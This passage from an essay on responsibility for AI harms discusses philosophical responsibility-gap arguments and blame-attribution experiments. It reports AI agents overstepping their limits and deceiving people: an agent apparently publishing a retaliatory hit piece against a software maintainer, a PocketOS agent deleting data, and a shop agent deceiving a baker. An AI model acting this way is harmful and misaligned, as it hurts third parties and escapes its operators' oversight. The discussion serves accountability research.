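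The operator later came forward anonymously. According to the statement that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the agent was a kind of social experiment, meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it. The operator mostly sent short messages, such as "respond how you want", and when the agent reported comments, usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" after the agent reported the bad reception. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which would contradict the denial, but a "not" is presumably missing.

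The operator also shared the agent's "soul document", a text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right, but also not to be an asshole. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. Much of his evidence bears only on the last possibility. The machine-like prose, the speed and the 59 hours of continuous activity suggest that software wrote the post, but they are also consistent with the operator telling the agent to retaliate and then leaving it alone. Shambaugh had to rely mostly on the operator's word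 and on signs of motive to judge whether the operator had directed the attack. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling. But the operator had reason to play down any involvement, and left the agent running for six days after the attack without explaining why.

The answer also depends on what "autonomous" means. Manita and Amari call a contribution autonomous if the agent acts without meaningful human approval of each action, and semi-autonomous if a human must approve the final submission. If the operator ordered the attack but never saw the text, Shambaugh would call the attack semi-autonomous. On Manita and Amari's definitions it is arguably autonomous, because nobody checked the post before it went out.

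An operator who orders an attack deserves a different kind of blame from one who neglects to watch the agent, and preventing the two takes different measures. The distinction doesn't affect the but-for test, because the operator set the agent running and is a cause in either case. Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario hardly matters, since easy and untraceable harassment is dangerous either way, which is a fair view for a potential victim to take.

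The best evidence would be the complete text that the models received in the hours before the post. It would include any instruction to attack Shambaugh, because a language model can follow an order only if it receives the order as input. One such instruction would prove that the operator directed the attack. Proving that there was none is much harder, because the investigator needs every input and some assurance that nobody has removed any. The companies supplying the models might have kept copies, but the operator had switched between several companies, so no single company had all the text. The operator's own records are gone. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and server, leaving the agent's internal structure "unrecoverable".

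Access logs for the blog could show whether the agent's software or a person uploaded the post. A dated history of the soul document, which Shambaugh asked for before the operator came forward, would show who wrote "Don't stand down" and when. He also asked anyone claiming to own the agent to prove it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts.

An investigator could also rerun the agent with the same soul document and rejection, and count how often it attacks the maintainer unprompted. The operator's story would be easy to believe if this happened in one run out of three, but a hidden order would look more likely if it never happened in a thousand runs. To run this test, the investigator would have to know which model wrote the post and what was in its memory at the time.

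*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent was the only identifiable actor in this case, and uses the case to argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try. That seems right about Rathbun now that the machine is gone, but people can change the arrangement before the next incident. Adam Schiavi, a doctor, proposes in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* that every agent should have a publicly named person who authorised what it may do, and that each action should be traceable to that person. If Rathbun had had a named person, Shambaugh would have known whom to ask on the first day, though he would still have needed the messages to check the answer.

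## Whether an autonomous machine leaves no one responsible

Some philosophers think a sufficiently autonomous machine can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In such a responsibility gap, an investigator could know everything about the harm and still find nobody who meets the conditions for blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes this from two more familiar difficulties. The first is that the culprit may be hard to identify. A man who steps in chewing gum may never learn who dropped it, but somebody did and deserves a reprimand. MJ Rathbun's operator was similarly hard to identify. The second is that many people may have contributed to the harm. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the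 designers had made mistakes too. The PocketOS deletion also had many contributors.

### The argument for a gap

The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the rule that blame requires control. Ordinary machines fit this rule well. The user learns from the operating manual how the machine will behave, and so takes over control of it from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with a working candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

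Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also could not have prevented all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. The manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but Matthias thinks such a statistic does not help to decide who is responsible for a failure.

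Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, takes the argument to war. An aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom to try for the war crime, and rules out the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine in turn. Put together, the two papers give this argument:

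1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could foresee and control what caused it.
2. When an autonomous machine acts, neither the people who made it nor the people who deployed it can foresee or control what it does.
3. So none of those people deserves blame for the harm.
4. A machine deserves blame only if people could punish it, which requires that it can suffer.
5. No machine now in prospect can suffer in the way that punishment requires.
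6. So the machine does not deserve blame either.
7. There are no other candidates, so nobody deserves blame.

Sparrow adds that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. But Matthias thinks people cannot do without machines that learn, so they will have to find some way to deal with the responsibility gap, both morally and legally.

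**The definition of autonomy matters in premise 2.** In the engineers' sense, an autonomous machine runs without human direction or oversight. The premise is then often true, but sometimes only because somebody arranged for the machine to run that way. The shop owner had no control over the email to the baker because she had left the approvals off and gone on holiday. Sparrow says that weapons which merely act without immediate human control raise no new ethical questions. He is concerned with machines whose actions originate in them and reflect their own ends, and he holds that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously in this sense. Premise 3 then follows very easily from premise 2. But a machine that has chosen its own ends looks rather like a moral agent, so the same definition makes it harder to deny that the machine is responsible.

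Sparrow answers that some agents fall in between, as child soldiers do. A child with a rifle makes real decisions that his commander does not control, yet he does not understand what he is doing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects machines to reach this middle position and stay there for the foreseeable future. The agents described so far probably haven't reached it, since they get their goals from users and training. Matthias's version of the argument fits them better because it requires only that nobody could predict or control the act. For instance, he says that people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast for them, and the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds.

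### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of several gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for a wrong, given what people intended, knew or controlled | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor cannot explain a diagnosis she made with an AI system |
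| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A government relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, or their ability or will to act on it | Engineers look only at the technical benefits |

A harm can leave one of these gaps without the others. If New York officials could not explain why the MyCity chatbot told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, the city had a gap in public accountability, even if somebody was to blame for launching the chatbot. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that these gaps have causes other than machine learning. Large bureaucracies produced gaps in culpability long before it, because each official contributed a little and could blame someone else.

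The gap in active responsibility is different in kind, because where it exists there is often someone to blame. An engineer who should have thought about misuse and did not is an obvious candidate. She has an excuse only if she was not at fault for being unaware of that duty, which is the question in the old dispute about John and the treadmill.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "fatalists", who think the problem is new and insoluble, "deflationists", who think it is neither new nor a problem, and people who think a technical or legal fix is enough. For example, software that explained every step an agent took would not make anyone read the explanation. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole arrangement of people and machines so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and stays within human capacities.

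### Knowingly taking the risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes premise 1. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but most people would still hold her responsible, because she knew that this might happen and chose to drive. In the same way, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows, or should know, that it might kill civilians, even if he does not know which ones.

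The example also counts against Matthias's remark about statistics. The driver knows only that people with her condition sometimes lose consciousness, and this seems to be enough to make her responsible, even though she does not know at which junction it will happen to her.

Sparrow considers a similar view, that using an autonomous weapon is like firing artillery knowing that some shells will miss. He objects that this treats a weapon that selects its own targets as if it were merely inaccurate. He is right that the comparison misdescribes the weapon, but it is not obvious how the difference makes the commander less responsible. If the commander knows that the weapon may attack the wrong people, he knows what he is risking, whether the error comes from the wind or from something like a decision.

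In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) concludes more cautiously that a gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. In his example, an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle that she cannot control or predict, without trying to find out what might go wrong, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle is. Königs does not deny that there are cases where a gap arises, but says that believers in the gap have yet to specify them. They need an example of behaviour that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine did the damage, but not if an autonomous machine did.

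Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the technology creates no such gap, because people's practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with it. He therefore disagrees with both the pessimists about the gap and the optimists who try to bridge it.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that the argument from risk has a limit. If nobody could have foreseen a harm, there may be a responsibility gap. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply that the same is true of bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, whereas those for AI are in dispute. Whether Crane should have checked what every token could do before starting the PocketOS agent depends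 on a standard of care that hardly existed.

The blame due to humans may also seem too small for the harm, as when a commander's careless risk leads to a machine massacring surrendering soldiers. The philosopher Christian List warns that the humans involved may deserve less blame in total than one person would for doing the same thing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call this comparison an anthropomorphic mistake. If the machine is not a moral agent, they say, one should compare it with a young child, and nobody expects a full adult's share of blame when a young child causes harm. But when a young child causes harm, people usually ask whether the parents were supervising.

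### Commanders and collaborators

Johannes Himmelreich attacks premise 2. In a 2019 paper on killer robots, he argues that a commander can have the control that responsibility requires, even though the weapon makes the final decision without him. Himmelreich hopes to support the more general idea that superiors can be responsible for what happens under them because they are in command.

Sparrow says that when armies of children take to the battlefield, "no one is in control". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same example to show that the officer who gave the child a gun is responsible for the civilians the child kills. The second reading is more natural. But arming a child is wrong even if nobody dies. Someone who deploys a well-tested machine for a good purpose has done nothing comparable, so the example does not show that he would be responsible for the people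 it kills. Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to hold officers responsible is most plausible in a case like that.

Sven Nyholm proposes thinking of an automated car as a partner in a collaboration where humans have the senior role. The humans decide where the car goes, watch how it performs and update its software, so on his account they remain responsible. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) replies that one can identify all the important humans and still not know how to divide the responsibility among them. In the PocketOS case, for example, everyone knows that Crane, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway were involved, but they could argue indefinitely about their shares of the responsibility. This is a serious practical problem, but it is the same one as in the ferry case, where several people were to blame rather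 than nobody.

### A gap in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, and there is no gap.

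They also explain why people think they see gaps in responsibility. Sometimes people assume that a terrible outcome must be somebody's fault when it was an accident. At other times they look only at whoever was directly involved and overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he is to blame for getting into it. With machines, the person indirectly to blame may be an engineer or a regulator who was nowhere near the accident. The same reasoning answers the fear that companies could use autonomous machines to escape blame, because anyone who sets up a machine for that purpose is to blame for doing so.

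On their view, a control gap remains. An agent has such a gap when its real control over what it does is weaker than the moral control it ought to have, or at least ought to imitate. They first gave this definition in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) and repeat it in the later paper. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A self-driving car lacks this ability, but its makers can build it to behave as if it had it, for instance by giving way to people who cross the road in the wrong place. If the car falls short, it exposes others to an unacceptable risk, and its makers and regulators have a duty to correct this.

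This moves attention to something people can fix before anyone is hurt. The argument that gaps are impossible is less convincing, because it depends on the definition of a gap. Königs defines a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system did, because the system was autonomous. That definition does not require blame to be fitting, so it contains no contradiction. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) is more conciliatory and proposes replacing the concept with two others, one for cases in which people do not know who is responsible and one for cases in which control is in the wrong place.

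The theory may also fail to address a victim's own questions. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines how people harmed by such machines can make sense of what happened to them, and gives an important role to feelings such as resentment. Learning that the machine's emulation of moral control was inadequate may do more to protect other pedestrians than to help the victim make sense of the harm.

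### Volunteering to answer for it

If nobody is responsible for a harm, perhaps someone could become responsible by agreeing to be. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener, in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, compares this to consent, which can make an act permissible simply because someone gives it. He doubts that people can make themselves deserve blame and punishment this way, but he thinks they can make themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened, meaning that others may demand an explanation and a response from them.

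Kiener's version is more modest and easier to believe. A minister who takes responsibility for a failure in her department owes the public some answers from then on, but an innocent man who confesses to a murder does not become guilty of it. Of the four gaps, the declaration fills the one in accountability and leaves the one in culpability open.

The people who most ought to volunteer to take responsibility may not do so. Rathbun's operator came forward late and anonymously, and denied ordering the attack. If operators have a duty to take responsibility, then their responsibility comes mostly from that duty, and the declaration only acknowledges it. A company could also pay a junior employee to accept responsibility in advance, which is presumably why Champagne and Tonkens require the volunteer to have high standing.

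### Whether a gap would be so bad

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. A doctor who has one ventilator for two patients may spend the rest of her life feeling responsible for a death, although she did nothing wrong. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare her this, but only if people accept that nobody bears the responsibility she would have borne.

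The weak point in this argument is that somebody has to decide how the machine will choose. Matthias describes a system for detecting lung cancer whose programmers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Before any patient arrived, they had already decided that it was better to frighten healthy people than to miss sick ones. Perhaps it is easier to make a tragic choice about strangers in general than about two particular people. That would help the doctor, but it only moves the responsibility to the programmers.

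Königs thinks that responsibility gaps, if they exist, are at least harmless. On his account, careless people can still be blamed, so they still have a reason to take care. This is his response to the usual fear that people who cannot be blamed will stop being careful. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that preventing harm may not require finding a culprit, since a programmer can often correct a system without anyone being punished.

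Apart from his concern about prevention, Sparrow thinks that killing people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them "like vermin". Königs replies that there are other ways to show respect, such as monuments or a minute's silence, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a message. The point about saving lives seems right, but a monument doesn't tell a family why their son died. Sparrow says relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. The army could tell them much of this by explaining why it used the weapon and what it knew of the risks, even if nobody deserved punishment.

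Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is largely about the word "gap". Königs says that if it means a lack of responsibility where responsibility is called for, he will say there are no gaps.

### Blaming the machine

The argument for a gap would also fail if the machine itself could deserve blame. In a 2021 paper on group agency and artificial intelligence, List compares AI systems to companies. People often blame a company for a disaster and not just its employees, and some philosophers think they are right to. A company can make a decision that everyone in it would personally reject. Suppose a board of three directors will recall a toaster only if it is dangerous, the factory caused the fault and the firm can afford a recall. Each director doubts a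 different condition, so each personally opposes the recall. But two of the three accept each condition, so the board orders the recall if it votes on the conditions one by one. List sees no reason in principle why a company or an AI system could not be responsible if it can make judgments about right and wrong, has the relevant information and controls what it does.

David Copp argues more directly that if an organisation does something seriously wrong and every member has a good excuse, the organisation must be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that wanting to blame someone cannot make an organisation a moral agent. If it cannot respond to moral reasons, it is exempt from blame, as a small child is.

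It is harder to say now whether an AI system can respond to moral reasons than it was when these philosophers began. The shop's agent deceived a baker, though it could probably have written a good paragraph on why that is wrong. Such a paragraph would not show that the agent understood why deception is wrong. A company has an advantage over the agent because it employs people who understand what a lie is and can object to one. Someone who thinks understanding is a matter of behaviour could still test the agent by checking whether it gives up a profitable lie when the lie would do more harm. An agent that did so reliably would have at least some of what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call moral control.

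Sparrow raises a separate objection about punishment. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would punish it only if it suffered, and suffered in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it into battle to spare human soldiers.

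A defender of List can reply that companies do not feel pain either, yet courts fine them. The fine works because people in the company mind losing the money. An AI system contains no such people, so a fine would work only if the system had been built to avoid fines or if the money belonged to someone else. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* does not rule out machines that feel pain. It describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and raises the question of whether it would still be nonsense to say that a robot could be in pain. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a robot deserve blame, just as it is not enough for a dog.

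### Personhood as a tool

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest that we don't need to settle any of this. They treat personhood as a set of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to something because doing so is useful, and they think a society can grant some of these without the others. It could make an AI system punishable without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

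Their main example is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and goes on running for years after its owner dies. Then it does some harm, and there is nobody to sue. Maritime law has long had a similar problem with ships whose owners are far away or hidden behind other companies. It allows a court to arrest the ship itself and, if the owners do not appear, to sell it and pay the victims. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. (They also discuss the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has been a legal person since 2017, to show that personhood can consist mostly of other people's duties.)

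Critics reply that making an AI system a legal person would help the people behind it evade responsibility. In 2019, Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham called the general pattern "agency laundering". Someone uses a technology to do something, then avoids explaining it to those who want an explanation by pointing to the technology. If the shop's agent were a legal person with only fifty pounds, the baker could sue it and recover fifty pounds, but the vendor and the owner would pay nothing.

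To prevent this, the law would have to require the agent to hold substantial funds and leave the humans open to blame and to claims against them. Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and its owner wants it back. An agent can be copied in minutes, so if one copy were seized without such funds, the owner would lose little. Leibo and colleagues' case is strongest for a truly ownerless agent, but someone launched even that agent without arranging for anyone to switch it off. A rule that applied only to ownerless agents would also give people a reason to make their agents ownerless.

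### Blaming the nearest human

People who fear a gap in responsibility can make the opposite error and blame whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may likewise absorb the blame, protecting the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators for not realising that a valve was stuck open, but the light on their panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

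On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Investigators found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, but her lawyers later said she was only listening to it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not prosecute, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from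 a crosswalk. The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then waited a full second because Uber had built in a delay to stop the car braking hard at false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of its operators and its failure to deal with people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The Board also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while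 impaired by drugs.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. No one else at the company faced criminal charges. Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

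Vasquez deserved some blame, because watching the road was her job and she was not doing it, but she could still serve as a crumple zone for everyone else. Uber put her alone in a car that rarely needed her to intervene, and relied on her to notice when it did. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's indirect blame applies to the managers who made those decisions. An employee who approves four hundred of an AI agent's requests a day could become a crumple zone too, if her employer blames her when one of them leads to disaster.

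### How much of an agent the machine has to be

These judgments do not depend on whether the Uber car was an agent. The argument from risk applies equally to a car whose driver has epilepsy, and Kiener's volunteer could also take responsibility for a collapsed bridge. People can make a machine safer without a theory of its mind, although Veluwenkamp and Hindriks express the duty to do so in terms of agents. A ship can be a defendant even though it makes no decisions. Matthias's gap requires only a machine that its makers and users cannot predict or control, such as his lift, which has no purpose beyond moving people around a building.

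Sparrow's argument requires much more agency. His weapon must have enough ends of its own to separate its acts from the commander's, but too little moral standing to deserve punishment. Blaming the machine itself requires still more, including some form of moral understanding and, if Sparrow is right, the ability to suffer. Danaher's argument falls somewhere in the middle, because the machine must in some real sense relieve the doctor of the choice, and a coin toss might do that too.

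A company that says its AI system acted autonomously has not yet given an excuse. If it means that no human was directing the system, people can ask who decided to run it that way. If it means that the system had goals of its own that no human can answer for, that is a far stronger claim, and the company should have to provide evidence. Either way, Uber's decision to put one person in the car instead of two needed an explanation.

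## How people divide blame between humans and AI

Philosophers argue about who deserves blame when an AI system does harm, but in practice jurors, employers and newspaper readers assign it, most of them without a theory of responsibility. Psychologists study these judgments by asking people to read short stories and rate blame. In some experiments people mostly blame the machine, and in others they tend to blame the human working with it.

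### The AI that robbed a bank

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran five experiments on one invented crime for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions. Fifty people from Britain and the United States rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without Brown and without the AI. Each rating had its own scale, so participants could give both Brown and the AI high scores.

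On average, people rated the AI higher than Brown for causation (80.4 versus 42.2), blame (78.4 versus 45) and foresight. Of their explanations for these ratings, 26% mentioned intent or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned that somebody had broken a norm.

The second experiment, with about 160 new participants, varied who decided what. In one version Brown explicitly orders the AI to break into the bank. Another repeats the original story. In a third, Brown only tells the AI that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would bring influence and sets out to get some. In the third experiment, another 160 people read versions with the roles reversed, so that the AI instructs Brown and Brown does the hacking. The average ratings for causation were:

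| Story | Brown | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the AI to hack the bank | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Brown asks for money, the AI decides to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 |
| The AI orders Brown to hack the bank | 84.4 | 56.3 |
| The AI asks for money, Brown decides to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 |

Letting the AI choose the means lowered Brown's rating by 31 points. Letting it choose the goal as well lowered his rating by only 3 more, a difference that could easily be chance. The second result matters because many philosophers think a machine's acts stop being someone else's once it has its own goals, and Sparrow's argument about killer robots depends on this view. Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have cared about who chose the crime, and the AI chose it in both stories. Since most agents choose their means, an operator who wants to look less responsible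 may only need to point to that choice, without showing that her agent had its own goals.

A difference can be real without being statistically significant. With just over fifty people in each group, the averages and their spread are compatible with a true difference in the AI's rating of up to about ten points in either direction. But they make it unlikely that choosing the goal matters as much as choosing the means.

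The wording of the stories may also have affected the result. In the version where the AI chooses only the means, it "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", which made its independence obvious even though it had no goal of its own. Brown is called "a malicious user" only in the version where he orders the hacking, so those two versions differ in his character as well as in the AI's freedom.

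People did not treat the human and the AI alike when the roles were reversed. When one party ordered the other to rob the bank, participants gave the human the higher rating whether he gave the order or followed it. When the hacker alone had chosen the crime, they gave the hacker the higher rating, but a human hacker got 92.7 and an AI hacker 79.5 for the same decision. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. That is plausible, since an order from a chatbot does little to excuse a man who robs a bank. The comparison is a little rough, though, because the two groups of participants joined separately and their average ages differed by about seven years.

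### Adding a developer, or another part

The fourth experiment, again with about 160 people, added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer had discovered that the system could suggest attacks on banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. Brown then ordered the hacking. The average causation ratings were 85.7 for Brown, 77.9 for the developer and 54.3 for the AI. In the other version, the developer had skipped adequate security tests, and Brown asked for money and went grocery shopping while the AI worked. The average causation ratings were 81.8 for the developer, 73.3 for the AI and 38.1 for Brown. The developer's average blame rating, 82.2, was well above the AI's 68.5.

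In the version of the story without a developer, Brown made the same vague request but did not go shopping, and he scored 50.9. Mentioning another human at fault apparently reduced the blame on Brown, but the AI's ratings did not change significantly.

Carro and Lagnado say this counts against the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI chooses the means. But both developers in the stories were careless or worse, and hardly anyone who believes in the gap would excuse them. People's readiness to blame somebody is also part of what makes a gap a problem, so it cannot show that no gap exists.

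In the fifth experiment, 160 people read about an AI system in two parts, a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the average causation ratings were 78.4 for the tool, 68.7 for the language model and 25 for Brown. Brown had scored 50.9 in the original story, where he did exactly the same thing. When he had ordered the hacking, dividing the system made little difference. Carro and Lagnado also report that the AI's rating fell from 79.5 to 68.7, but the lower figure is for the language model alone, and the tool scored about as much as the undivided system had. The drop in Brown's rating is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a lawyer could make a user look less responsible by describing the software as separate parts.

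### Sharing the work with an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people can assign a human more responsibility when the human's partner is an AI than when it is another human. They ran four experiments with a total of 1,801 people. Each participant read about two partners, either two humans or a human and an AI system, who process loan applications at a bank. An audit finds the pair responsible for a mistake, but the story doesn't indicate which partner made it. Participants then divided the responsibility using sliders from 0 to 100, where a higher score assigned more to the human they were judging, who was sometimes the participant.

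| Mistake and person judged | Participants | Partner is an AI | Partner is human | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, oneself | 302 | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsified finances, someone else | 602, with the next row | about 65 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers, someone else | | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| Loans too big to repay, oneself | 296 | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| Discrimination, oneself | 601, with the next row | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
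| Discrimination, someone else | | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect was about as large for misfiled paperwork as for falsified finances. It also appeared when people judged themselves, although people usually like to shift blame elsewhere.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible when the partner is an AI because they see the AI as bound by its instructions and the human as able to question or override it. In the second experiment, people rated the human as more autonomous relative to the partner when the partner was an AI. This difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI partner raised the human's responsibility. The results did not support two other explanations. Working with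 an AI did not significantly increase the threat people felt to their self-worth. People also credited the AI with less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

The evidence about autonomy is limited because participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, and on similar sliders. Some may have decided to blame the human first and then described that person as freer. The comparison is also with a human who has a human colleague, so it does not show that people always blame the human more than the AI. In the first experiment, participants assigned slightly over half of the responsibility to the AI.

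### Two drivers and a pedestrian

Awad and Levine (2020) had found something similar using stories about cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. In every story a pedestrian dies. When the main driver steers correctly and the backup swerves into the pedestrian, people blamed the backup, with no reliable difference between human and machine. When the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup fails to step in, both make a mistake. In those cases, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine for blame and causation in each of the first two experiments (786 and 382 participants).

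People blamed the machine less when it shared the driving with a human. When the machine was the main driver, its average blame rating for the same mistake was 57.2 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup. An earlier version of the work, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), reports that people rated the human and the machine as about equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not seem to explain this. The reduction in blame varies widely, however. In the largest experiment, with 2,000 people, the difference between human and machine was under 3 points.

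In some real crashes, both the human and the machine fail. In 2016, neither a Tesla's Autopilot nor its driver braked for a white trailer, and the driver died. Awad and Levine recount that rumours spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but there turned out to be no evidence for this. In Tempe, Uber's car and its safety operator both failed. The discount would help to explain why people in her position become moral crumple zones.

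### Why the experiments disagree

Much of this fits a simple rule. If people can tell which party chose the wrongful act, they blame that party, whether human or machine. If both did wrong, or nobody can tell which did, they tend to blame the human more. The rule covers Brown's vague request, his explicit order, the two kinds of car crash and the bank's loan team.

In *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) asked 321 people about decisions that a human and an AI had made together. They varied whether the participant took part or watched, and whether the outcome was good or bad. Carro and Lagnado report that participants tended to give the AI more of the responsibility, which one would not expect from the loan experiments. Carro and Lagnado also cite two other 2025 studies. Peidong Mei and colleagues found that people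 blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, while Mengxuan Helen Qiao and colleagues found that people blamed humans and AIs roughly equally in health care. The task evidently affects how people divide blame, though nobody has worked out exactly how.

The way researchers ask the question also affects people's answers. A slider between two partners forces people to take responsibility from one to give it to the other, while Carro and Lagnado's separate scales let them blame both fully. Someone who thought the loan officer and the AI were both entirely to blame would have had to put the slider in the middle, as would someone who thought neither was to blame.

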